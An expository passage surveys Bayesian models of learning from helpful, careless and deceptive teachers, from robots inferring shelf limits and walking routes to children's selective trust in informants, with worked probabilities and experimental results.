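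Their proof concerns how much a literal robot can learn from one move. Suppose the move is one of $k$ equally good moves for the person's true goal, and one of $m$ equally good moves for a rival goal. If the robot starts with a belief $b$ in the true goal, then even a person who never makes a mistake cannot raise it above

$$\frac{m\,b}{m\,b+k\,(1-b)}.$$

In the grass example, there is one good route if the grass is off limits and two if it is fine, so $k=1$ and $m=2$. With even prior odds, the formula gives the same 2/3 as before. If the robot instead starts out 80% sure that the grass is fine, then after watching someone keep to the pavement, it still puts the probability that the grass is off limits at only 1/3. It may well walk on the grass, even though the person had no clearer way to warn it. Lazarski and Fisac call such a robot "short-term incorrigible".

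The limit applies to one move at a time. If the person takes the pavement twice more, the literal robot's belief in "off limits" reaches 2/3, though it may already have walked on the grass by then. The pedagogic robot responds just as strongly to moves that weren't signals, so a person who happens to prefer the pavement convinces it that the grass is off limits. Someone who wants to manipulate it also has more control.

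The consequences of reading too much into an example therefore matter. In the grass example, the robot makes a needless detour, and in the shelf example, a misleading 3 leads it to leave a strong shelf half empty. In both cases the pedagogic robot errs on the side of caution, and the literal robot is more likely to do damage.

But this result depends on the two examples chosen. Suppose the teacher instead says that a load of 10 is too heavy for the shelf. The most informative warning would be the lightest load that is too heavy, so the pedagogical learner concludes that the limit is 9. A literal learner that assumes the teacher picked at random from the loads that are too heavy gives a limit of 9 a probability of only 0.39. If the limit is really 6, and the teacher mentioned 10 because they were holding that load, the pedagogical learner will put a load of 9 on the shelf and break it.

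### Allowing for more than one kind of teacher

A designer doesn't have to choose between the two assumptions. The learner can give a probability of 0.9 to a helpful teacher, who always shows the limit itself, and 0.1 to someone who puts random safe loads on the shelf. Its likelihood for seeing a 6 is then $0.9+0.1/6$ if the limit is 6, and $0.1/m$ for any higher limit $m$. After one example, it believes in 6 with probability

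$$\frac{0.917}{0.917+0.048}=0.95.$$

It learns almost as fast as the pedagogical learner. If the limit is 10 and the person shows a 3, it is still badly misled and gives 3 a probability of 0.89, but it also gives 10 a probability of 0.01. If it later sees the shelf hold 8, it rules out every limit below 8, and its belief in 10 rises to 0.30. The purely pedagogical learner had given 3 a probability of 1, so the same observation rules out its only hypothesis, and updating by Bayes' rule would mean dividing by zero.

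That breakdown can serve as a warning. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, say that when a robot observes a human choice it thought impossible, it should fall back on some safe behaviour. The designer of a purely pedagogical learner would have to supply that behaviour in advance.

Mixing in a random teacher also protects the learner in a different way than lowering $\alpha$ does. The table compares the two on three lessons. In the last lesson, the limit is 6, and a teacher who is trying to help shows 5 because of a small error of judgement.

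| What the learner assumes | Belief in 6 after a 6 | Belief in 10 after a misleading 3 | Belief in 6 after a near miss of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 4 | 0.70 | 0.00004 | 0.24 |
| Helpful 0.9, random 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Helpful 0.5, random 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

The mixed learners beat the $\alpha=4$ learner on the good lesson and the misleading one. They do worse on the near miss because they expect a teacher to be either perfect or not trying. A low $\alpha$ suits teachers who mean well but choose clumsily, and a mixture suits settings where some people aren't teaching. A designer can combine the two.

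The 0.1 can mean that one person in ten never teaches, or that everybody is random in one lesson out of ten. The difference matters once there is a second example. Suppose the same person shows 3 and then 8. A learner that makes the first assumption concludes that the person is random, because a helpful teacher would have shown the same load both times, and it divides its belief among 8, 9 and 10. A learner that makes the second assumption takes the 3 for a lapse and the 8 for the real lesson, and becomes 98% sure that the limit is 8. If the person was just storing things on a shelf with a limit of 10, that learner has been misled twice. To do better, a learner has to treat helpfulness as a property of the person and estimate it from the person's record.

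The mixture also protects the learner only from the kinds of teacher it includes. Someone who wants the shelf to look weak can show 3 again. A helpful teacher would do the same if the limit were 3, so a second 3 cuts the learner's belief in 10 from 0.01 to 0.001, and each further 3 cuts it by roughly another factor of ten. If the learner had also allowed for a teacher who shows 3 whatever the limit is, like the one in the example of the good and bad teachers, its belief in 10 would not fall any further, however many 3s it saw.

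In the grass example, a robot that considers humans equally likely to be literal or pedagogic would assign a probability of 0.8 to "off limits" after seeing someone walk on the pavement. Its average penalty would be 0.02 with pedagogic people and 0.18 with literal ones, close to the better robot in each column. In theory, then, being unsure adds very little to the penalty. But Milli and Dragan's blended robot, which was unsure in much the same way, did no better with real people than the purely pedagogic one. A mixture helps when people fit the categories the designer has listed, and their participants evidently did not.

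### Teachers who help but see things differently

Even a helpful teacher won't share the learner's exact assumptions about which examples go with which hypotheses. Several mathematicians have studied how much harm a small mismatch does in cooperative inference, where teacher and learner repeat the two pedagogical equations until the numbers stop changing. With uniform priors, this amounts to repeatedly rescaling a table of examples against hypotheses, first so that each row adds up to 1 and then so that each column does.

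Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018), in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference*, proved that this process always settles. They also proved that if the table has as many examples as hypotheses, a small enough change in the table makes only a small change in the result. However, they note that the result can change by more than any fixed multiple of the change in the table.

A shelf with only two possible limits, 3 and 10, and two possible loads, also 3 and 10, shows why. A load of 3 fits both limits and a load of 10 fits only the higher one, so the table is

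$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with loads as rows and limits as columns. After rescaling, a load of 3 means a limit of 3 with certainty. Now replace the 0 with a small number $\varepsilon$, to allow for someone wrongly presenting 10 as safe on the weak shelf. The learner's belief in a limit of 3 after seeing a 3 becomes $1/(1+\sqrt\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ it falls to 0.91, so a change of 0.01 in the table has moved the result by nine times as much. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the result moves by 99 times as much as the table.

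Changing an entry that was already positive affects the result less than changing a zero. In one of Wang and colleagues' three-by-three examples, raising an entry from 1 to 1.5 changed the result by at most 0.034, while raising a 0 to 0.5 changed it by up to 0.155. A designer should therefore worry more about wrongly treating an example as impossible than about getting a probability slightly wrong. *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication* (2019) adds that partners who notice a mismatch can approximately correct for it without redoing the whole calculation.

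Mistakes matter more when a teacher gives examples one at a time and adapts each one to what the learner should believe by then. In *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference*, Wang, Wang and Shafto (2020) proved that the learner reaches the truth if the teacher knows the learner's starting beliefs. In their simulations, the learner usually got there faster than an ordinary Bayesian learner given random examples. But if the teacher is wrong about those starting beliefs, the learner may settle permanently on a false answer, whereas an ordinary learner eventually reaches the truth from any starting beliefs that don't rule it out.

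Wang and colleagues conjecture from their simulations, but have not proved, that these failures have a limit. If the teacher thinks the learner gives the truth a probability of 0.25, and the learner's actual starting beliefs are within 0.05 of what the teacher supposes, at most 20% of lessons should fail (0.05 divided by 0.25). The researchers also compared the two kinds of learner in a small grid where teacher and learner valued delayed rewards slightly differently. Both coped with this difference, but the cooperative learner did somewhat less well.

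In all of this work, the teacher is trying to help and knows the right answer, and the mismatches between teacher and learner are small. The stability results don't apply to someone who isn't trying to teach, such as a person storing things on a shelf, and still less to a seller, who may have a reason to mislead.

The teacher and learner can also have different ideas of what the teacher was able to show. If a shelf can hold a weight of 10 but the teacher has nothing heavier than 6, she will show 6, and the pedagogical learner will conclude that 6 is the limit. Literal reward learners have this problem too, because they also compare what a person did with what that person could have done. In Freedman and colleagues' example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger packet beside them. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that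 she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

They simulated such errors in four grid worlds containing lava. If the best option was open to the human and known to the robot, a robot that overlooked some of the human's other options tended to be overconfident, and one that imagined extra options tended to be underconfident. These two errors provably cancel out on average. The worst results came when the human and the robot each considered options that the other did not, and only the robot had considered the best option. In the extreme case, the robot can take the human's choice as evidence for the opposite of what the human wants. In another simulation, the human considered only routes that ended at the goal, and so overlooked a route that avoided the lava. The robot assumed that the human had seen and rejected this route, so it badly misjudged the human's preferences.

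A robot that can ask questions can assume different levels of helpfulness for different parts of what it sees. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a robot that works out from a person's demonstrations which features of the task they taught reliably and which they left unclear. It then asks the person to compare pairs of possible movements, choosing the pairs that should reveal the most about the unclear features. In the shelf example, the robot would ask about 7 instead of concluding from a 6 that 7 is too heavy. An indifferent teacher has no reason to give a false answer, so one question could correct the mistake. But a seller who wants to sell a second shelf would still say that 7 is too heavy.

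## Estimating an informant's knowledge and intent

A learner that keeps a record of each informant's answers can do better than one that makes the same assumption about everybody. It can start by asking questions it already knows the answers to. When an informant gets one wrong, the learner has to work out why. Someone who calls a spoon a duck may not know the word, or may know it and want to mislead. The reason affects how the learner should use the informant's next answer, since it can rule out what a liar says but should treat an ignorant person's answer as no better than a guess.

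In *Epistemic trust*, Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012) model a learner that estimates an informant's knowledge and intent while learning from what the informant says. They wanted to explain how young children decide whom to believe about the names of things, but the same calculation works for any learner and any question with a fixed list of answers.

### The model

Suppose an informant names an object. The model has five variables:

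- $s$, the state of the world, which here is the object's correct label
- $k$, the informant's knowledge, which is 1 for someone who knows and 0 for someone who doesn't
- $h$, the informant's helpfulness, which is 1 for someone trying to help and −1 for someone trying to mislead
- $b$, the label that the informant believes is correct, which the learner never sees
- $\ell$, the label that the informant gives

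The learner hears $\ell$ and uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the object and the informant together:

$$P(s,k,h\mid \ell)\propto P(\ell\mid s,k,h)\,P(s)\,P(k)\,P(h).$$

If a child already knows that the object is a spoon, $P(s)$ is 1 for "spoon" and 0 for every other label, so the child can learn only about the informant from the answer. If the object is new to the child, each of the $n$ possible labels starts with a probability of $1/n$.

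To find the likelihood, the learner considers everything the informant might believe and adds up the possibilities:

$$P(\ell\mid s,k,h)=\sum_b P(\ell\mid b,h)\,P(b\mid k,s).$$

A knowledgeable informant always believes the correct label. An ignorant one believes a randomly chosen label, which may happen to be correct.

The informant then chooses what to say according to the rule

$$P(\ell\mid b,h)\propto P(b\mid \ell,h)^{h}.$$

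This is the teacher's half of the pedagogical equations, with $h$ in place of $\alpha$. An informant with $h=1$ favours labels that lead the listener to share his belief. When $h=-1$, the exponent replaces each probability with its reciprocal, so he favours labels that lead the listener away from his belief. Suppose there are four objects, each with its own label, and on hearing a label the listener gives probability 0.7 to the object it names and 0.1 to each of the others. An informant who believes the object is a spoon then says "spoon" with probability 0.7 if he is helpful and about 0.05 if he is deceptive.

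The model's deceptive informant has to be naive and expect the listener to trust him. In the equation as printed, the listener knows $h$, so a deceptive informant's only solution is to use all four labels equally often. If he avoided the label he believed was correct, a listener who knew he was deceptive could rule out the label he gave.

People are not helpful or knowledgeable all the time, so the model gives each informant a tendency $\theta_h$, the chance of being helpful on any one occasion. The learner's prior for this tendency is a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion:

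$$\theta_h\sim\text{Beta}\big(\gamma\beta,\ \gamma(1-\beta)\big).$$

$\beta$ is how helpful the learner expects people to be on average, and $\gamma$ is how much evidence it takes to change that expectation. Each informant also has a tendency to be knowledgeable, with a prior of the same form. If the learner could see intentions directly, then after $m$ helpful acts out of $N$ it would expect help next time with probability $(\gamma\beta+m)/(\gamma+N)$. With $\beta=0.6$ and $\gamma=1$, four unhelpful acts would lower this probability to 0.12. With $\beta=0.95$ and $\gamma=5$, the values that Shafto and colleagues chose for a child's own teacher, the same four acts would lower it only to 0.53. But the learner sees only labels, so it has to average over the intentions that could have produced them.

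### What one mistake tells the learner

The calculation is easier to follow if each informant has a fixed type. Suppose there are four possible labels, and the learner thinks an informant has a 0.6 probability of being knowledgeable and, independently, a 0.6 probability of being helpful. Helpful informants always say the label they believe is correct, and deceptive ones pick one of the other three at random. *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust* (Eaves and Shafto, 2016) uses this all-or-nothing rule for labels in a later version of the model.

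The informant now names an object that the learner knows.

| Type of informant | Chance of a correct label | Prior | After one correct label | After one error | After two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledgeable and helpful | 1 | 0.36 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Knowledgeable and deceptive | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Ignorant and helpful | 1/4 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Ignorant and deceptive | 1/4 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

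The last type gives the right label a quarter of the time by accident. He believes a wrong label three times out of four, and in a third of those cases he picks the right one as his lie.

One correct label raises the probability that the informant is helpful from 0.6 to 0.91, the sum of the two helpful rows. If the first label is wrong instead, that probability falls to 0.33, and "knowledgeable and deceptive" becomes the most likely type, at 0.44. A second error raises that type's probability to 0.52, because a knowledgeable and deceptive informant always gives a wrong label, while an ignorant one is sometimes right by chance.

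This conclusion depends heavily on how helpful the learner expected people to be. If the prior on helpfulness is 0.9, after one error the learner assigns "knowledgeable and deceptive" a probability of only 0.17 and mostly concludes that the informant doesn't know. It needs seven errors in a row before it considers deception more likely than not, whereas the learner with a prior of 0.6 needs two.

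The ignorant and helpful informant corresponds to the mistaken teacher, and the knowledgeable and deceptive one to the manipulative teacher. The table has no row for the indifferent teacher, who says any label that comes to mind. He is right a quarter of the time, so this learner can't distinguish him from someone who is ignorant. That does little harm if the learner only wants to know whether to believe the next label, but it would matter if the learner wanted to know whether asking him to take more care would help.

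### Four experiments with children

Shafto and colleagues compared their model with four experiments on three- and four-year-olds.

In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007) measured how children respond to different rates of error. They showed 41 children films of two women naming four familiar objects. In one film, one woman named all four correctly and the other named none correctly. In the other films, the women got four and one right, or three and none. The children then saw objects they had no name for, such as a sprinkler head. They chose which woman to ask, heard each give a different made-up name, and said which name they thought was right.

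Four-year-olds preferred the more accurate woman in every film, but three-year-olds preferred her only when she had made no mistakes. When she had got three out of four names right and the other woman had got them all wrong, the three-year-olds accepted her names exactly half the time.

The simplified learner shows how an assumption about helpfulness could produce this pattern. Like the learner in the full model, it chooses between the women in proportion to their chances of naming the next object correctly. A woman who is sometimes right and sometimes wrong must be ignorant, if types are fixed, so her chance is 0.25. A woman who has been wrong four times is probably a liar, so her chance is 0.09. The learner therefore asks the first woman with probability $0.25/(0.25+0.09)=0.74$. But if the learner is certain that everyone is helpful, it concludes that both women are ignorant and has no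 reason to prefer either. The table compares the simplified learner's choices with the share of children's questions that went to the more accurate woman. It doesn't show the fit that Shafto and colleagues obtained with the full model.

| Accuracy of the two women | Four-year-olds | Learner with helpfulness prior 0.6 | Three-year-olds | Learner with helpfulness prior 0.9 | Learner certain of helpfulness |
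|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 100% and 25% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 75% and 0% | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

Pasquini and colleagues ran a second experiment with 57 other children. In one film, one woman was right three times and the other was right once. Four-year-olds accepted the more accurate woman's names more often but didn't ask her more often. The simplified learner would treat both women as ignorant and have no preference. The full model, which lets the same person be knowledgeable on one occasion and not on another, predicts a weak preference or none.

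In the second experiment of *Choosing your informant*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) filmed a teacher from each of two preschools, so that each child knew one of the women and not the other. Three-year-olds and four-year-olds both began by preferring the teacher they knew. Each child then watched one of the women name four familiar objects correctly while the other got them all wrong. Three-year-olds went on preferring their own teacher whichever woman had been wrong. Four-year-olds chose their own teacher more often than before if she had been right, 93% of the time. If she had been wrong, they asked her 45% of the time and accepted the names she gave 52% of the time.

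These four-year-olds stopped preferring their teacher but did not switch to the stranger, since 45% and 52% are close to an even split. Shafto and colleagues nevertheless describe them as switching, and their model predicts a switch. The children who did switch were 20 five-year-olds, who asked their own teacher only 20% of the time after she had been wrong. Eaves and Shafto later applied the model to this group, and it did not reproduce the sharp reversal.

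The third experiment, by Corriveau, Fusaro and Harris, tested whether children could judge informants without knowing the right answer. Four people pointed at the same time to show which of three unfamiliar objects had a certain name. Three always agreed, and the fourth always pointed to a different object. Children sided with the majority. When the dissenter and one member of the majority later gave different answers about new objects, children slightly preferred the member of the majority.

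The model does the same because ignorant people rarely agree by chance. Eaves and Shafto calculate that three people who each point at random to one of three objects will all choose the same one with probability 1/9, and will do so four times running with probability 1/6,561. Liars who know the answer agree more often because they avoid the correct object and choose between the other two. Three of them would agree with probability 1/4, or 1/256 for four rounds. These figures assume that nobody is colluding. Three liars who had settled on an answer beforehand would agree every time, and a learner that assumed they were independent would trust them more with each round.

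The fourth experiment is the only one in which the children had direct information about intent. Mascaro and Sperber hid a sweet under one of two cups, and a puppet looked under both. At first, four-year-olds always chose the cup the puppet pointed to. After the experimenter warned that the puppet was "a big liar" who always told lies, they chose the other cup about 77% of the time. Three-year-olds heard the same warning and still chose the cup the puppet pointed to.

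### How well the model fits

With priors of 0.6 on both knowledge and helpfulness, the model's predictions correlated at 0.82 with four-year-olds' choices. Shafto and colleagues say in the main text that this correlation covers all four experiments. But their appendix gives the same figure in describing the search for the best priors, which used only the accuracy and majority experiments. When they chose the priors using just one of those two experiments, the overall correlation fell to 0.72 for one and 0.63 for the other.

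They set the priors for the other two experiments by hand. To represent the warning about the puppet, they lowered the prior on helpfulness to 0.1 and raised the prior on knowledge to 0.9. In the simplified version with two cups, these priors give a probability of only 0.14 that the sweet is where the puppet points. The model thus reverses its choice largely because they built distrust of the puppet into its priors. This shows that the equations can represent distrust, but it is weak evidence that children use them.

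For three-year-olds, the best prior on helpfulness was 0.9. Shafto and colleagues also tripled the strength of that prior, but left the prior on knowledge at 0.6. On their account, three-year-olds are as good as four-year-olds at judging what people know, but they expect people to be helpful and need more evidence to give up that expectation.

Shafto and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation, that three-year-olds may not know what "liar" means. To support their own explanation, they cite an experiment in which one person named objects correctly, another named them wrongly, and a third drew attention to them without naming them. Four-year-olds preferred the accurate person to the one who gave no names, but three-year-olds didn't. If a child already expects people to be helpful, seeing someone be accurate gives the child little more reason to trust them.

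Memory could also be part of the answer, because a child who forgets a teacher's mistakes will keep trusting that teacher, whatever the child expects of people in general. Corriveau and Harris asked children just after the film, and again a few minutes later, which teacher had been better at naming things. When the familiar teacher had made the mistakes, three-year-olds' correct replies fell from 67% to 27%.

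### Whether children judge intent at all

Many researchers have explained the same results without mentioning intent, proposing that children track how much each person knows and simply get better at it with age. Pasquini and colleagues suggest that three-year-olds distrust anyone who has made a single mistake, while four-year-olds compare how often people are wrong. Philosophers have also developed formal theories of trust based only on an informant's knowledge.

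Some evidence fits this view well. In *When Being Right Is Not Enough*, four- and five-year-olds heard two accurate informants and preferred to ask the one who had answered without help. The informants differed in what they knew, and nothing suggested that either wanted to mislead. Corriveau and Harris asked children whether a teacher who had called a brush a plate didn't know the word or was just pretending. At least half of every age group said she didn't know it, but with only these two options, children who suspected deception could not say so.

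Children's preference for accurate people doesn't show whether they consider intent as well as knowledge. A learner that considered only knowledge could still prefer a woman who was right three times out of four to one who was always wrong, provided it allowed that people know some things and not others. But only a learner that also considered intent could treat an answer as evidence that the answer was false. In one experiment, a puppet pointed to one of two cups to show where a sweet was, and four-year-olds chose the other cup 77% of the time. If they had thought he merely didn't know where the sweet was, his pointing would have carried no information, and they should have chosen the other cup about half the time. They must have treated his answer as evidence that the sweet was somewhere else, which makes sense only if he knew where it was and wanted to hide it. However, an adult had already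 told them about his intent, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have worked it out from his mistakes.

Eaves and Shafto tried to settle the question with more data. They fitted the model to 24 sets of results from 11 studies, whose participants ranged from eight-month-olds to adults. For each set, they tried 4,000 combinations of the four numbers that describe the priors and kept the five combinations that best reproduced the results. They then looked for links between these numbers and the participants' ages using CrossCat, a statistical method that finds variables that help to predict one another.

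Eaves and Shafto found that the priors on helpfulness changed with age, while the priors on knowledge did not change markedly. The results from 18-month-olds were consistent with a firm belief that everyone is helpful. By five and a half, this belief was weaker and closer to neutral. They predict that children who have met more unhelpful people, for instance because they have older siblings or go to daycare, should give up the belief sooner.

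Helpfulness has so much influence in the model because the learner can judge better whether to believe an informant from knowing their intent than from knowing whether they are knowledgeable. Suppose there are four labels and the learner gives even odds to everything it doesn't know. An informant it knows to be helpful will be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for an unhelpful one. An informant it knows to be knowledgeable will be right 50% of the time, compared with 25% for an ignorant one.

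However, this analysis doesn't test the rival view directly. Eaves and Shafto fitted only the full model, because earlier work with three experiments had found that a model based on knowledge alone suited three-year-olds but not four-year-olds. They say the result is partly due to their including studies designed to show how children's understanding of helpfulness develops. In one game, an adult who had hidden a sticker pointed to the empty cup ten times in a row, and younger children kept believing the adult. They left out 24 studies that the model could not be applied to without changes, and also the experiment with the lying puppet.

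The separate fits also constrain the parameters only loosely. Two of the combinations that Eaves and Shafto list for seven-year-olds put the prior on helpfulness at 0.02 and 0.13, and it is hard to believe that seven-year-olds expect so few people to help them. Eaves and Shafto say they were looking for trends across studies, not for sensible values in each one. The trend is consistent with children learning to doubt people's intentions, but a designer shouldn't treat the fitted numbers as measurements of how much children trust people.

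### Answers the learner cannot check

In the worked example, the learner could judge the informant because it already knew the object's name. Suppose it doesn't, and the informant says "toma". With priors of 0.6, the learner believes this with probability

$$0.36+\frac{0.4}{4}=0.46.$$

The first term is the chance that the informant is both knowledgeable and helpful, and the second is the chance that he is ignorant but happens to be right. When the learner has no idea which label is correct, every type of informant is equally likely to say "toma", so hearing it doesn't change the learner's beliefs about him. Even after he has named a thousand unfamiliar objects, if none of the names has been checked, the learner will give the next one a 0.46 probability of being correct, the same as the first. With a very long list of possible labels, lucky guesses become negligible and the figure falls to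 0.36, the chance that the informant is both knowledgeable and helpful.

If the informant first names a familiar object correctly, the learner's belief in the next unfamiliar name rises from 0.46 to 0.84.

A learner shouldn't become more confident when an informant repeats an answer, because mistaken people and liars can repeat themselves too. But the model's equations, applied unchanged, would make it more confident. In the model, an ignorant informant forms a new belief each time he speaks, and a deceptive one picks a new lie, so only a knowledgeable and helpful informant reliably gives the same answer twice. A simplified learner that counted each repetition as a new answer would believe that an object was called "toma" with probability 0.46 after hearing the name once, 0.71 after hearing it twice and 0.89 after hearing it three times. This problem didn't arise in the experiments because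 each informant named each object once. To avoid it, the learner should treat an informant's later statements about the same object as copies of the first.

The robot with the shelf can use the same method. With eight possible limits and priors of 0.6, it assigns a probability of 0.41 to a limit stated by a stranger. If it first asks the stranger about another shelf that it has already tested, and gets the right answer, the probability for the new shelf's stated limit is 0.89. Engineers similarly estimate a separate reliability for each person who labels their training data, and some have tried to get language models to weigh advice by its source.

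But suppose the stranger is selling the new shelf and has nothing to gain by lying about the old one. He can tell the truth about the old shelf, and passing the robot's test will make his lie about the new one more convincing.

### Telling the truth in order to deceive

Shafto and colleagues note that real liars rarely lie all the time and that people may tell the truth in order to deceive, but they leave this to future work. In the simplified case, a single correct label reduces their learner's probability that the informant is "knowledgeable and deceptive" to zero, and after four correct labels the learner believes the next one with probability above 0.99. A manipulative informant can therefore gain almost complete trust by correctly naming four objects that the learner already knew.

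Economists had studied this strategy much earlier. In a 1985 paper on credibility, Joel Sobel showed that an enemy can gain by giving accurate information for a while and then lying when enough is at stake. Suppose an informant could gain 1 from a successful lie on each of four small questions and 20 on a fifth. If he lies about the first and the learner finds out, he gains at most 1 and loses the chance of being believed later. If he answers all four truthfully, he gives up at most 4 and can expect to gain 20.

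The learner can allow for this by adding a patient deceiver, who tells the truth until the stakes are high. Suppose half of the 0.24 that it gives to "knowledgeable and deceptive" belongs to this type. A helpful expert and a patient deceiver will both get every small question right, so correct answers can't separate them. As the record grows, the learner becomes sure that the informant is one or the other, and its belief that he is helpful approaches

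$$\frac{0.36}{0.36+0.12}=0.75.$$

Even a thousand correct answers won't make the learner any more confident that the informant will tell the truth when the stakes are high. The learner should then rely on him in a high-stakes case only if the harm from a lie would be less than three times the benefit of the truth. A learner that doesn't consider that an informant might lie only when the stakes are high would be almost certain of his honesty and accept a far larger risk.

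The full model's tendencies let the learner forgive an occasional lapse, which is sensible with honest people who sometimes slip, but they also create a different weakness. If a learner with the four-year-olds' priors knew that someone had been helpful 100 times and unhelpful once, it would still expect help next time with a probability of 0.99. Helpfully naming a spoon counts as much as telling a lie that breaks a shelf, so the learner would still trust an informant who lied once in every hundred answers, always when lying benefited him most.

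To tell a patient deceiver from a friend, the learner needs the answer to a question that a deceiver would have good reason to answer falsely. In the example, one truthful answer to a high-stakes question would rule out the patient deceiver and raise the 0.75 almost to 1. But the learner has to check the answer before acting on it. Otherwise, it will discover a lie only after suffering the loss.

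## How well children and adults detect misleading people

People constantly learn from informants they haven't vetted, so a designer might want to copy how people guard against bad ones. The four experiments behind the 2012 model suggest that four-year-olds stop trusting informants who make mistakes, and that three-year-olds are slower to do so. Later work has tested how long children keep believing someone who is plainly lying, and how adults respond to an adviser whose motives they know.

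### Eight lies in a row

In *Young Children Have a Specific, Highly Robust Bias to Trust Testimony* (Jaswal, Croft and colleagues, 2010), an adult hid a sticker under one of two cups. She told some three-year-olds that it was under the other cup. With other children, she said nothing and put an arrow on the wrong cup. Each child played eight times, with different cups, and could keep any sticker they found.

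At first, all the children looked in the wrong cup. Those who saw the arrow soon learned to search the other cup, and found about five of the eight stickers on average, according to Live Science's *The Best Way to Lie to a 3-Year-Old*. Those who heard the adult speak averaged 1.4. Nine of these 16 children never found a sticker, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Young Children Are Especially Trusting of Things They’re Told*. A child who was guessing would have only a 1/256 chance of missing all eight, so these nine were still doing what the adult told them.

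In a second experiment, a lying speaker misled children more when they could see her as well as hear her.

*The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* offers an alternative to the obvious reading that children trust speech more than other signals. A misled child may go on trusting the person. Because an arrow is an unfamiliar signal, a child could decide that it marks the empty cup and that the adult had been helpful all along. A child who hears "It's under the yellow cup" can't reinterpret it that way. If so, the children who saw the arrow learned a code and may not have become suspicious of anyone.

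Politeness is another possible explanation. In *The Quest for Truth*, some children tested a surprising claim for themselves and found that it was false. With one kind of experimenter 43% of them still endorsed the claim afterwards, and with another kind 29% did. But agreeing with an adult costs nothing, whereas children in the sticker game gave up a sticker each time they searched where she told them to. (The cost was a little lower than it looks, because the experimenters occasionally gave a sticker to children who kept failing.)

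*Epistemology for Beginners* proposes that young children can understand that a statement is false, but that their trust in people hides this ability. Shafto and colleagues give a similar account, in which three-year-olds start with a strong expectation that people will be helpful. The sticker game gives some idea of how strong that expectation would have to be. The adult hid the sticker herself, so she knew where it was. Suppose a child expects people to be helpful 95% of the time and counts each lie as an unhelpful act. To still expect help on the eighth round after seven lies, the child would have to give that initial expectation as much weight as about eight observations. Shafto and colleagues used a weight of five for a child's own teacher, and with that weight the child would expect help with a probability of only 0.40. Either these children trusted a new adult more firmly than the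 model assumes children trust their own teacher, or something other than a prior affected their responses, such as difficulty in suppressing a habit of believing what people say.

### Distrust between three and six

In *Dealing with conflicting information* (2010), children watched an adult hide a toy and then heard her say it was somewhere else. Four- and five-year-olds looked where they had seen her hide it, but most three-year-olds looked where she said it was. Jaswal (2010) found in *Believing What You're Told* that two-and-a-half-year-olds also believed statements that contradicted their own expectations about the physical world.

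Yet much younger children can tell when a familiar thing has the wrong name. *Children's Selective Learning from Others* (Nurmsoo, Robinson and Butterfill, 2010) describes a study in which 16-month-olds heard someone misname pictures of things like a ball, and 94% of them responded with the right word. But three-year-olds don't seem to readily treat a person's falsehoods as a reason to doubt what that person says next.

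Knowing that someone enjoys misleading people doesn't seem to make three-year-olds reject that person's advice. In *The Development of Distrust*, Vanderbilt, Liu and Heyman (2011) showed 90 children aged three to five a series of informants who gave advice about a hidden sticker. Some were helpers, happy to give correct advice, and others were "trickers", happy to give incorrect advice. Three-year-olds tended to accept advice from both.

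Children begin to allow for competing interests at around five, for instance by doubting an opponent in a game. *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests* argues that distrust and deception should in theory develop together, because distrusting a rival means anticipating a lie. However, the children in that study distrusted their rivals but did not deceive them.

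A 2025 field experiment, *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children*, tested whether children aged three to six would leave with a stranger. When the stranger gave inaccurate information, most five- and six-year-olds refused, but younger children were less sensitive to the errors. Checking a stranger's accuracy is sensible, but a stranger who has learned the right facts can pass the check, just as a patient deceiver can pass a learner's test questions.

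*The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) presents three meta-analyses, which together pool the results of 88 experiments from 51 studies of three- to six-year-olds.

- Children preferred knowledgeable informants to less knowledgeable ones, with a pooled effect that the researchers call medium to large. Four-year-olds did so more than three-year-olds.
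- Children also preferred informants with positive social characteristics, again with a medium-to-large effect.
- When one informant knew more but had negative social characteristics, three-year-olds did not favour the one who knew more. Children of four to six consistently did.

Older children may be right to give less weight to social characteristics such as familiarity or a shared accent, because these are weak evidence about whether someone means to mislead. This result need not contradict Eaves and Shafto's finding that an informant's helpfulness matters more to a learner than the informant's knowledge.

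A preference between two informants also doesn't show how much a child trusts either of them. *Living in a digital ecology* tested 180 Chinese preschoolers, who were about four years old on average. Those who learned words from a person tended to trust that person even after earlier mistakes. The liar in the sticker game had no honest rival either. A child might well choose the better of two informants and still believe the worse one when nobody else is there, which is the situation of a learner with a single unvetted teacher.

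### Reasoning about knowledge or following cues

Preschoolers who prefer accurate people might be working out what those people know. Or they might ignore anyone who has been wrong without asking why, as adults do with a clock. Nurmsoo and colleagues call the first interpretation rich and the second lean, and describe evidence for both.

In one experiment, a speaker misnamed objects while wearing a blindfold. Three- and four-year-olds knew that the blindfold had caused her mistakes, but they still trusted her less because of them after she took it off. In another, a speaker had to name the colour of a toy hidden in a tunnel, which she could feel but not see. Children forgave her errors, but they were much less likely to believe a speaker who had looked at the toy and still got the colour wrong. Nurmsoo and colleagues suggest that children may be stricter about names because a wrong name does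 lasting damage, or that comparing two speakers made the blindfold task too hard to follow.

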